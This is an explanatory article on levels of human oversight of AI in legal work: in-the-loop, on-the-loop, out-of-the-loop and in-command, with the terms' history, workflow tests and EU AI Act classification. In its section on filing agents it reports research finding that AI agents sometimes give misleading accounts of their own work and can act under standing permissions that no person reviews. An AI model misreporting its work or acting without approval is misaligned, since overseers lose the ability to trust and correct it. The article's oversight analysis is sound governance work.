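# Human-in-the-loop, on-the-loop, in-command and out-of-the-loop: levels of human involvement when AI is used in legal decisions

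## What the four levels mean and where the terms come from

Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, human-in-command and human-out-of-the-loop describe the part people play when an automated system does something with consequences. The oldest term comes from mid-twentieth-century control engineering, where it referred to the operators of missile fire-control systems. Lawyers and regulators now apply the terms to artificial intelligence (AI), including AI that drafts contracts, court filings and judgments. The legal decision can be a court's judgment, an arbitrator's award, an official's determination of, for example, a benefits claim, or a lawyer's choice to send a letter or file a document. A draft becomes a decision, and affects somebody's rights, only when a person issues it or a system issues it without human involvement.

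Suppose a law firm represents a supplier with unpaid invoices. The firm's AI system reads the invoices and the contract and writes a demand letter, in which the firm sets out the supplier's claim, asks for payment by a certain date and threatens to sue.

If the firm has a human in the loop, the letter waits until a lawyer opens it, corrects the interest calculation if necessary, and approves it. With a human on the loop, the system emails the letter at four o'clock unless a lawyer watching the outgoing list pulls it first. The lawyer can also send a correction afterwards. If the lawyer is on holiday, every letter still goes out under this arrangement, whereas with a human in the loop none would. With the human out of the loop, the system sends the letter without anyone approving or watching it, and the firm learns of a mistake when the debtor complains.

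Human-in-command concerns whether and how the system is used. The partners decide that it may write to companies but not to private individuals, only about debts under £10,000, and never where the debtor disputes the invoice. They can also switch it off. They can make or neglect these decisions regardless of how each letter is sent.

### How a language model drafts, and what can go wrong

A language model writes such a letter. It is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). From the user's instructions and documents, it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the letter is complete. Developers train the model further to favour useful and correct answers, but the basic procedure has no step for looking up facts.

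This is why a model can hallucinate, that is, present false content as fact. Legal citations are especially vulnerable because they follow a regular form: two parties, a volume, a series of reports, a page, a court, a year. A model that has processed many citations can fill every slot with something probable and produce a case that no court decided. Training can make this worse if it rewards right answers but gives no credit for admitting ignorance, because the model then scores better by guessing. Many legal products now connect the model to a search tool or a database of cases, which makes wholly invented cases less likely. The model may still cite a real case for a rule the court never laid down, or give the limitation period of the wrong country. False statements read as smoothly as true ones, so the prose gives the reader no sign of an error.

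The person who checks the draft is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report against autonomous weapons by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets. The operator has only about half a second to veto the system, and few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. A lawyer with two hundred letters due out at four o'clock has longer than that, but perhaps not much longer for each letter. In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) raise the same worry about judges. They propose explanations that a human user can follow and training in the system's known limits, but concede that many machine-learning systems cannot yet supply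 the explanations.

### The definitions

The best-known definitions come from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by its advisory group, the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The guidelines name only three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. They leave out human-out-of-the-loop because the group was listing ways to secure human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act later made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

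The group repeated its definitions a year later in a checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). There, human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene during "every decision cycle". Human-on-the-loop means that a person can intervene "during the design cycle of the system" and monitor its operation. Human-in-command means that a person can "oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

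In legal work, this wording misses a distinction that lawyers need. A capability to intervene is weaker than a gate, meaning an approval step without which an output has no effect. Suppose a firm's software shows a stop button for every letter and sends the letter if nobody presses it. The lawyer can intervene in every decision cycle, so the firm could tick "human-in-the-loop" on the checklist, yet the letters could still go out unread. The wording for human-on-the-loop has a different problem, since it includes work at the design stage, which a firm that buys a finished product never does.

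Definitions that turn on the moment when an output takes effect avoid both difficulties:

- Human-in-the-loop: no output takes effect until a person has contributed to it or approved it.
- Human-on-the-loop: outputs take effect by default, while a person monitors and can stop, change or correct them. That power is an override.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: no person approves or monitors the individual output before it takes effect.
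- Human-in-command: someone has authority over the system as a whole, and settles whether, when, for what and under which limits to use it.

The distinction between "in" and "on" the loop matches the causal test in Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which is whether the process could have produced its output without the person.

The term "human-in-the-loop" covers systems that involve very different amounts of human work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these systems using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can put a question to an outside source, called an oracle, and continue with the answer. In this scheme, the person is the oracle. The paper counts a question as real only if different answers can lead to different final outputs, and it does not count stopping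 the program as an output.

In what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, the program takes no real input from the lawyer, who can only let the letter go out or stop it. In endpoint action, it takes input exactly once, at the end, when the lawyer chooses whether to send a firm version or a conciliatory one. In involved interaction, the lawyer gives input more than once, with no limit fixed in advance. For example, the lawyer corrects a date, asks for a softer closing paragraph, gets a new draft and corrects that. Chiodo and colleagues favour this last pattern for safety, because the person has more chances to notice a problem before anything goes out, but it also makes the outcome less predictable and harder to explain.

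They treat trivial monitoring as a kind of human-on-the-loop. But under the definitions above, a letter that cannot be sent without the lawyer's approval is human-in-the-loop, even if the lawyer gives it little thought.

### Why the four are not one ladder

It is tempting to rank the four from most human to least. A ranking does exist for part of the ground. Amoroso and Tamburrini, adapting a scheme by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, list five types of control over a weapon, and their list translates easily to the demand letter:

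1. The lawyer writes and sends it.
2. The program proposes several letters and the lawyer chooses one.
3. The program writes one letter and the lawyer must approve it.
4. The program writes and sends it, and the lawyer can stop it.
5. The program writes and sends it with no further human involvement.

The first type hardly needs a label, because the machine does none of the deciding. The second and third types are human-in-the-loop, the fourth is human-on-the-loop and the fifth is human-out-of-the-loop. Human-in-command is not on the list, because the list doesn't cover who allowed the program to write to debtors.

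Three of the terms describe a person's relation to each output, while human-in-command describes authority over the system and can be combined with any of the three. For example, a firm might have a human in command but out of the loop when its system sends routine payment reminders that nobody at the firm reads, under strict limits that a committee set and reviews each quarter. There can also be a human in the loop with no one in command, as when a junior lawyer pastes a client's facts into a public chatbot, edits the result carefully and sends it, although nobody at the firm has ever decided whether staff may use the chatbot.

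The expert group evidently expected users to combine the arrangements, since its checklist lets them choose "as many as appropriate". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining them according to the stakes, with individual approval for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. For the debt-collecting firm, that might mean a lawyer approves each letter to a private individual, while someone monitors the list of outgoing letters to companies.

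### Where the terms come from

Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched old technical reports for the terms and found "human in the loop" in print as early as 1958, in a progress report of the US Naval Research Laboratory. They suspect that engineers were already saying it in the 1940s. The phrase referred to a control loop, in which a sensor measures how far a weapon is off its target, a controller works out a correction, a motor applies it, and the sensor measures again. A person who does one of those jobs is in the loop.

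In 1954 two researchers on such systems, Birmingham and Taylor, had already treated the operator as a component to be described mathematically. This was difficult because people change how they respond to suit the task. Their adaptability makes up for many bad designs, but it also means that an equation for an operator's behaviour on one machine fails on the next. Birmingham and Taylor advised giving the operator no task "more complex than that of a simple amplifier" and using hardware instead wherever feasible. The phrase "human in the loop", which organisations now use as a reassurance, thus began as a name for a component that engineers hoped to simplify or remove. Birmingham and Taylor recognised that people might also monitor the machine for safety, but they kept this separate from what they meant by a human in the loop.

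"Man out of the loop" was a catchphrase by 1963, when Joseph Shea, manager of the Apollo programme, mentioned it and suggested that the matter was often one of semantics. A writer in 1988 described it as military jargon for removing people from a control system entirely. "On the loop" came later. Anderson and Fort's earliest example, from 2000, concerns touch-feedback devices that let people feel virtual museum objects. By 2011 the phrase described a person who monitors software as it plans drone missions. In a passage quoted in *Losing Humanity*, the US Air Force used it in much the same way, predicting that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

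The debate over robotic weapons used the three terms together. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch sorted these weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human input (out of the loop). Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on the same subject that used different terms. Human Rights Watch (2013) equated the on-the-loop weapon with the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and the out-of-the-loop weapon with its "autonomous weapon system", although the directive also used the second term for supervised systems.

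In its 2012 report, Human Rights Watch classed an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous, whatever its label, if the supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. This decision is directly relevant to law offices and courts.

Legal scholars soon took up the vocabulary. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) titled their article on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict *Out of the Loop*. Amoroso and Tamburrini then extended the weapons debate to courts. They argue that judges who use AI need control that can prevent or remedy its errors and keeps someone accountable, and that a human must remain the recognisable source of decisions about people's freedom and property.

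"In command" has a separate history and two meanings. The first is command of a single flight, minute by minute. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, written for NASA, Billings (1991) started from the pilot's responsibility for the safety of the flight. Billings argued that the operator must be involved in order to command, and informed in order to be involved. The operator must also be able to monitor the automated systems, so those systems have to behave predictably.

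The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions, set out a broader idea in its opinion *Artificial Intelligence*, adopted on 31 May 2017. Its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for a "human-in-command approach" in which people decide "if, when and how AI is used", including whether they want machines to do certain jobs or make medical decisions at all. Anderson and Fort date the term to the expert group's 2019 guidelines and note a few unpublished online uses from 2017. The committee's use therefore deserves more credit than they give it.

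The 2019 definition and the use of human-in-command in legal work are both much closer to Muller than to Billings. Billings's pilot corresponds to the lawyer working on a single file, whereas the people in command are the partners, the court administration or the ministry. Billings's conditions are still useful here. A managing partner who approved the letter-writing system in January and has received no figures on errors or complaints since then has too little information to command it well.

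### Rival usages and objections

The terms still have no settled meaning. Since the early 1990s, "human in the loop" in machine learning has meant people who help train an algorithm, for instance by labelling examples or correcting its answers. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a contract tool as human-in-the-loop because lawyers marked up its training data, even if no lawyer sees the contracts it drafts for customers. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) adapts its title from "greenwashing" and uses the word for language that makes a system sound safer than it is. The paper suggests first asking whether the person is helping the machine to learn or taking part in the decision.

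They also distinguish a control loop from an information loop. Someone who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" wants to know what is happening and does not normally expect to act. A partner who receives a copy of each demand letter as it leaves is in the loop in this sense, but does not approve the letter first. Their more basic objection is that decisions contain no loop in the engineering sense, because the outcome does not routinely return to the source of the information. They would rather describe who is involved, what those people can see and when they can intervene. This criticism of the metaphor is fair, but definitions based on when an output takes effect do not depend on the metaphor.

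Other writers have added further terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card for UK defence projects, both use "over the loop", but with different meanings. Two papers from 2026 build on Baum and Laux and widen the range of times at which human-on-the-loop oversight can happen. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* applies the term to people who review a system's work periodically. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* applies it to people who set limits before the system runs, arguing that the older models assumed identifiable points at which a person could step in. There may be no such points when an AI agent carries out a long task by itself.

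| Term | Where it occurs | Meaning there | Nearest of the four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-over-the-loop | Singapore's model AI governance framework (2020), according to Anderson and Fort | Another name for human-on-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop |
| Over the loop | *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* | Setting objectives and reviewing overall performance | Human-in-command |
| Over-the-loop | *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?* | Strategic oversight without detailed control | Between human-on-the-loop and human-in-command |
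| Asynchronous human-on-the-loop | *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* | Periodic review, for instance of logs | Human-on-the-loop only while the reviewer can still correct the output |
| Anticipatory human-on-the-loop | *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* | Setting constraints before the system operates | Human-in-command |

People who agree on what the terms mean can still disagree about a case, because they draw the loop in different places. The defence card gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which then flies to the area, finds the target with its own radar and steers itself in. A human is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Similarly, a lawyer who approves a template and a list of three hundred debtors, then leaves the system to fill in and send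 the letters, is in the loop for the batch but out of it for each letter. A claim about the level of human involvement is therefore unclear unless the person making it says what counts as the output.

Anderson and Fort object to all of these terms. Engineers created them to get good performance out of control systems, and they treat the person in two incompatible ways, as a component to remove when possible and as an overseer to keep. In their view, the terms measure how dispensable people are, which is a poor basis for ethics. They also find human-in-command so general that designers of complex technology would find it very hard to put into practice. They point out that switching the system off cannot solve every problem once a factory has built the system deep into a production line.

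One proposal is to rate people's inclusion, guidance and persistence in the community that produces a technology, each from 1 to 3. A safety driver in a self-driving car, who can do little except press a red button, counts as in command under the 2019 definition but scores close to the bottom of this scale.

The point about command is strong for law firms and courts, where a claim to be in command may mean only that "we can always turn it off." But the scale offered as a replacement measures something different, which is how far a lawyer took part in making the technology. A firm could score well on it while sending out demand letters that nobody had read.

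## How to tell which level a legal workflow is at

A supplier's label is weak evidence of the level at which a firm works. Luminance, a company that sells AI software for contracts, describes its negotiation tool as "Autonomous by default, human in the loop by choice." By default the tool sends revised drafts to the other side and reacts to the replies without anyone's approval, so two firms can buy the same product and work at different levels. To find the level, someone has to follow a document through the office and ask, in this order:

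1. What exactly is the decision, and when does it take effect?
2. What happens if the person responsible does nothing?
3. If the output goes ahead anyway, can that person act before it takes effect, or at least correct it afterwards?
4. Who can change the system's limits or withdraw it altogether?
5. What are the answers for each of the other steps in the workflow?

### Working through the questions

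The description of the decision needs to be narrow enough to identify when the decision takes effect. "Debt collection" is too broad, but "sending this letter to this debtor" is specific enough. A letter takes effect when it leaves the firm, and a court order takes effect when the court issues it. A research memo may have no effect until a lawyer relies on it.

The level is usually clear from what happens to a draft letter if the person reviewing it does nothing. If the letter stays in the queue, it needs human approval and a human is in the loop. If it goes out, the person can at most override the software. Office manuals can be wrong about this, so the surest check is to leave a test letter alone and see whether it is sent. Timers are easy to miss. If the software treats a draft as approved after two working days, the person has only those two days to override it.

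An override also works only if someone is watching and has time to use it. Chiodo and colleagues describe the March 2018 collision in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The employee in the driver's seat could brake or steer at any moment. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and gave its first warning with 0.2 seconds left. The employee, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the crash. Similarly, a lawyer who is notified only as a letter is being sent has almost no time to stop it.

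A workflow where a person can correct an output only after it has taken effect still counts as human-on-the-loop if someone actually reviews the outputs and corrects errors soon enough to matter. For example, a second letter can correct a wrong interest figure, but a corrected court order does much less for a tenant who has already been evicted.

A firm should be able to name the person who can change or withdraw the system. If only the supplier's engineers can lower the £10,000 limit on the debts the system handles, nobody at the firm is fully in command of it.

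The last question matters because a document passes through several stages before anyone sees it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) describes a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that divides automated work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can acquire and analyse information unsupervised and still wait for a lawyer before it acts.

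### Approval and veto on the older scale

The boundary between "in" and "on" the loop appears in a much older scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank published the ten-level scale in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents. The levels range from 1, where the computer offers no help, to 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human.

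In the wording that Shneiderman reproduces, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". A lawyer might see the same draft and the same two buttons at both levels. If the lawyer presses neither button, the draft is sent only at level 6, once the time runs out.

The two levels also leave different records. An approval has a name and a time attached to it, even if the person who gave it read nothing, while a lawyer who simply doesn't object leaves no such record. If a client complains six months later about a letter sent at level 6, the firm may be unable to tell whether the lawyer read it and was content or never read it.

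The scale is less useful as a measure of how much control people have. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control, when a good design can offer a lot of both. A tool that drafted an entire contract and let the lawyer compare versions, trace each clause to its source and undo any change would be at level 5. So would a tool that offered only a finished contract and an "approve" button, though it would give the lawyer less control.

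Newer scales need careful reading because a level's name may not show whether the AI waits for approval. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), which examines how far software developers are willing to let AI act for them, uses five levels. At the fourth, "monitored", the AI decides and acts by default while the developer keeps an optional veto, so it corresponds to human-on-the-loop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also proposes five levels. At its fourth, the user is an "approver", which sounds like human-in-the-loop, but the agent asks for approval only in specified risky situations and does everything else by itself. Such a legal agent might ask before paying a court fee but not before emailing the opponent. The "user" in this scale can also be another AI agent, so a promise of user approval doesn't guarantee that a person approves anything.

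### Why a routine sign-off is still a gate

A practical way to apply Baum and Laux's causal test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. They call a human in the loop "constitutive" of the output and a human on the loop "corrective".

A workflow with a mandatory sign-off is therefore still human-in-the-loop, however routine the sign-off has become. Routine makes the review worse, but letters still can't go out without the lawyer's approval. Reclassifying the workflow as human-out-of-the-loop would confuse how the firm has arranged the work with how well the lawyer does it, and would leave no separate term for a firm that sends letters without anyone's approval.

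Baum and Laux also conclude that human oversight, as a safeguard, is always a form of human-on-the-loop. An overseer in their sense is prepared for the task, able to monitor the system and intervene, and outside the ordinary chain of production. Someone who must click for the process to continue is part of that chain. A perfunctory approval step may therefore protect people less than a well-prepared monitor who can override the system.

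This is hard to reconcile with legal practice, where most people think of supervision as a partner having to approve a trainee's letter. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, and give the example of the driver of an autonomous car, who chooses the destination and also watches the driving. But they warn that combining the roles creates conflicts. In a law firm, the lawyer whose approval releases the letter may also have a billing target that depends on releasing it. Baum and Laux suggest having a second person, at another level of the organisation, look for patterns across many cases, or designing the software to show where the user's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

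They divide human-on-the-loop by timing into three forms. In the synchronous form, a person watches the system work and can step in at once, as when a lawyer follows a negotiation on screen and can halt it. In the asynchronous form, a person reviews the system's work periodically. In the anticipatory form, a person sets limits before or between runs, which counts here as human-in-command. If the partners read last quarter's letters, correct three of them and then tighten the limits, they are reviewing old letters asynchronously and exercising command over new ones.

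Review of a batch before release is a gate if the batch waits for the reviewer. If the batch goes out at a set time regardless, such as Monday morning, the reviewer has an override until then. This holds even though both kinds of review can look asynchronous, since the reviewer reads the documents some time after the system wrote them.

### What the person can change

A gate may give a lawyer a great deal of influence over a document or almost none. The formal account by Chiodo and colleagues, which treats the person as an oracle that a program consults, helps distinguish the two cases.

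Let *x* be the facts of a case and *g*(*x*) the result of the program's work on them. In trivial monitoring, the output is *g*(*x*). The program computes a total function, meaning that it reaches an answer for every input by itself. In endpoint action, the program converts the original problem into a single question for the person, whose answer is the output, *f*(*g*(*x*)). This is a many-one reduction, with the person as the oracle. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program can ask the person several questions, and each may depend on all the earlier answers.

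Their example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, it offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores. In endpoint action, it offers several and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver enters "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner prompts for times, luggage and companions and may then recommend the train. Similarly, a lawyer who can only approve or reject a claim form can stop a bad claim, while one who can choose among three versions can change its tone or amount. If the program prompts the lawyer for what the client hopes to achieve, the exchange may end with a settlement offer instead of a claim.

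The number of questions a tool asks is a poor guide to the lawyer's influence. A drafting tool that always asks the same ten questions could combine them into one long question on a form, so Chiodo and colleagues rank it only slightly above endpoint action. A question may also contribute nothing by itself. They imagine a program that has to guess a number *n*, the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. Learning whether *m* is even does not narrow down *n* until the program also receives the answer to whether *k* is even, which settles whether *n* is odd or even. Whether a question matters therefore depends on the entire computation, which a law firm can rarely inspect.

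It is hard to establish in practice which type of arrangement a legal workflow uses. Anyone can show that a person is present, but it is much harder to show that the program uses what the person contributes. The program might request something it could work out itself, or collect an answer and ignore it. A firm can at least run the same file twice with different answers and compare the drafts. Identical drafts would suggest that the answers made no difference, although one such test proves little about other files.

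People can also give up influence that the design gives them. Chiodo and colleagues cite SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores for banks. The banks were supposed to make their own lending decisions, but relied on the scores so heavily that the Court of Justice of the EU treated the scoring as the automated decision. A clerk who accepts every score above a threshold and rejects the rest does no more than one line of code could. Chiodo and colleagues describe the SCHUFA case as endpoint action that slipped back into trivial monitoring.

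More interaction also makes it harder to trace which contribution led to the result, and therefore who is responsible. The model applies whatever the quality of the person's answers, which might come from a coin toss. For that reason, Chiodo and colleagues add a list of ways these arrangements fail, grouped into five classes. The table pairs each class with an invented example from legal work.

| Class of failure | Examples in Chiodo and colleagues | What it might look like in legal work |
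|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Hallucinations, reasoning errors, biased outputs | The draft cites a case that no court decided |
| Process and workflow | Too little time to react, late notification, too little power | A lawyer receives forty briefs at five o'clock for filing by six |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete or incomprehensible outputs, poor training | The screen shows the draft but not the documents behind it |
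| Human component | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | A junior lawyer doubts a clause but doesn't want to delay the partner |
| Exogenous circumstances | Unreasonable laws, conflicting requirements, too few resources | A court's caseload doubles and its staff does not |

The classes of failure are based more on experience than on measurement. One team member advised more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022 and repeatedly heard developers dismiss a problem as human error and therefore not their responsibility. The team then compared these observations with earlier research. The list is a reasonable aid for finding weak points, but it doesn't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

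Their account of the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 shows how several classes combine. The detection system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty was on the third day of the job. A guard had to check the attic in person but went to the wrong building. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade, even though the alarm had worked and people were in the loop throughout.

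Each arrangement is prone to its own failures. In trivial monitoring, the person may lack the means to investigate a problem. Endpoint action depends on a single moment of judgment, and a confusing screen or time pressure can impair that judgment. Repeated interaction can tire the person, and a long exchange can give a false impression of careful engagement.

### Four legal workflows

A brief that a lawyer must sign is human-in-the-loop, because it cannot stand if the lawyer does nothing. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the legal-technology organisation EDRM reproduces, requires an attorney of record to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, unless the party has no lawyer. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

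The signature is much weaker evidence of reading. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court documents without considering the significance of signing. The signature also looks the same whether the lawyer only signed, which Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, or rewrote the argument with the program over several drafts, which they call involved interaction.

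Suppose a system sends contract redlines (proposed changes marked on a draft) to the other side unless the firm's lawyer stops them within an hour. This workflow is at level 6 on the older scale, and it is human-on-the-loop as long as somebody is watching. If the other side's draft arrives at 2 a.m. and the redlines go out at 3 a.m., nobody is monitoring them, and the same workflow is human-out-of-the-loop until the office opens.

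The lawyer who arrives at eight may still be able to withdraw the changes. In English law, for example, a party can generally withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, which leaves little time for correction if the other side also uses software that answers at once. Some companies do without the hour. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics research centre (CTL), gives the example of Walmart, which uses AI to negotiate terms for restocking frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. The system works within limits set beforehand, so the level of human involvement is in-command.

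**Court payment orders in batches.** Suppose a court uses software to prepare four hundred orders a day against debtors who have not disputed a claim. A judge opens the list, can read and remove any order, and releases the rest with one click. No order issues without that click, so a human is in the loop for each of them. If the judge spends twenty minutes on the list, each order gets an average of three seconds. That is a good reason to worry about the quality of the review, but it doesn't change the classification.

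Small changes to the software can change a workflow's level. If the judge sees only the number of orders and must release all or none, a human is in the loop for the batch but out of the loop for each order. If the orders issue at five o'clock unless the judge holds them back, the judge is on the loop. The same is true if a judge checks issued orders the next morning and can cancel a wrong one before anyone enforces it. A quarterly report on error rates comes too late to prevent enforcement, so it is useful only to the people in command.

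The debtor's right to object doesn't put a human on the loop, because debtors don't monitor the court's system. They learn of the order only after it has taken effect against them, and some will throw the notice away.

**An agent that researches, drafts and files.** Here a single label for the workflow would conceal most of what matters. A lawyer gives the agent a file and asks for a motion. The agent searches a database, keeps some cases and discards others, writes the motion, and submits it through the court's electronic filing system. The answers might look like this:

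| Step | If the lawyer does nothing | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The agent selects cases and discards others | The agent carries on, and nobody sees what it discarded | Human-out-of-the-loop |
| The agent drafts while the lawyer follows on screen | The draft goes on, though the lawyer can halt or redirect it | Human-on-the-loop |
| The agent files after the lawyer approves the motion | Nothing reaches the court | Human-in-the-loop |
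| The agent files under a general permission | The motion reaches the court | Human-out-of-the-loop |

The two ways of filing could be hard to tell apart from outside. Under Rule 5 of the same federal rules, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, a filing made through a person's account with their authorisation counts as signed by them if their name is on the signature block. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, in *What constitutes an electronic signature?*, applies a local rule under which anyone authorised to act for the account holder can produce that signature by using the login. This evidently suits lawyers whose assistants file for them. If an assistant reads the motion and decides to submit it, there is a human in the loop, although it isn't the lawyer. If an agent has the password and a standing instruction to file whatever is ready, the motion can carry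 a lawyer's signature even though no person has approved it. Whether a standing instruction amounts to authorisation under the rule is a separate legal question.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats logging in and submitting a document as virtually signing it, so it lets only attorneys and people who represent themselves register for electronic filing. This rule limits who can hold an account but can't by itself keep software from using one.

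An approval gate at the end also does little to check the earlier steps. The lawyer who approves the motion can check every case in it but will not see the unfavourable decision that the agent discarded. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and note that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the alternative, approving each action, impossible by construction when an agent works through a long task. Monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, and later review needs a record of what the agent did. For the motion, that record would include at least the searches and the discarded cases, which the lawyer could read before approving the filing.

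### Whether the person can and will disagree

The five questions show where a person stands in a workflow and what power that position carries, but not whether the person can recognise a bad draft or is willing to reject it.

A person's ability to oversee an AI system depends partly on having a view that did not come from it. Baum and Laux separate "complementary" arrangements, in which the person could have reached the same judgment independently, from "hybrid" ones, in which the judgment could not have the same content without the system. A person in the loop can be in either position. A judge who weighs a risk score against the evidence and a personal impression of the defendant is in the complementary position. A young lawyer who has learned from the firm's drafting tool what a normal indemnity clause looks like is closer to the hybrid one, and may read the tool's clauses carefully and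 sincerely approve them. Mitchell and colleagues fear that long use of AI wears down the skills reviewers need, and that users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to them. Experiments can measure how often reviewers actually miss errors.

A reviewer's willingness to disagree with an AI depends on whether disagreeing seems worth the trouble. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, but the organisers used the comments only once to update the assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments made any difference, and an improved interface did not remove the doubt. Eight tutors on one statistics course are limited evidence about lawyers,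 but an associate whose corrections never seem to change the next draft has the same reason to stop making them.

A firm also cannot tell which level a workflow is at from its approval records. A year without a rejected draft could mean that the system is excellent or that the lawyer has stopped reading the drafts.

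## What human involvement the law requires in the EU and the UK

Human involvement matters under two kinds of law, product safety and data protection, though neither EU nor UK legislation uses the four levels. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is product-safety law. It sorts AI systems by their purpose and puts duties on the provider (the body that develops a system or puts it on the market) and the deployer (the body that uses it under its own authority). Data protection law covers decisions about people, whether or not AI is used. The EU has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has had its own version, the UK GDPR, since leaving the EU.

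Anyone choosing a level of human involvement for legal work in the EU needs to know whether the AI Act classes the system as high-risk, what oversight the Act then requires, and whether the decision is "solely automated" under data protection law. The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act, so a UK firm whose work stays in the UK needs to consider only the data protection question.

### Which legal AI is high-risk

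Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, grouped into eight areas. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case. It also covers similar systems for alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which includes arbitration and mediation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed reading of this provision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities are likely to follow the Commission. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a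 final version by the end of 2026. It had apparently not done so by early December.

The Commission interprets "judicial authority" to mean a body that decides cases, such as a court or, in some countries, a special tribunal. Court administrators, notaries and regulators such as competition authorities are not judicial authorities, even though a court may later review a regulator's decision. Public prosecutors normally come under a separate point on law enforcement.

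In ADR, the Commission looks at whether the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitral award generally binds them as a judgment would, so an arbitrator's drafting tool is within point 8(a). Mediation usually ends in a voluntary agreement, so a mediator's tool usually isn't. A tool is also covered if the outcome binds only one side, as in consumer schemes that bind the trader but not the customer. Separately, the 2025 amendments to the EU directive on consumer ADR require a scheme that uses automated means in its decisions to tell the parties, who can ask for a human to review the outcome.

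Point 8(a) does not cover a law firm's own drafting tool. The Commission excludes even tools that help lawyers submit procedural documents, because lawyers act for a party and not on behalf of the court. It draws the same distinction between court-appointed experts and experts hired by a party. Point 8(a) therefore does not cover the systems that write demand letters and contract redlines, or the agent that files motions under a standing permission without any lawyer reading them.

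Other parts of the Act may still apply to the firm. If it used AI to assess private debtors' creditworthiness, point 5(b) could make that system high-risk, and a tool for selecting trainees could come under point 4(a). Systems that help officials decide benefits claims are listed in point 5(a), and those that help them decide asylum applications are listed in point 7(c).

The Act also has a general duty on AI literacy, which covers the firm's drafting tool too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty in July 2026. A firm must now take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

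The Commission illustrates point 8(a) with examples, which also appear on a web page, the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| What the system does for a court | Class in the draft | Limits and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, or parts of them, from the case file | High-risk | It helps with both the research and the application of the law |
| Drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders from structured data and templates | High-risk | It is too close to the decision for any exemption |
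| Analyses the facts of a case and suggests precedents and how they apply | High-risk | A plain keyword search would not be |
| Transcribes hearings | Not high-risk | This could change if it also summarised the key arguments |
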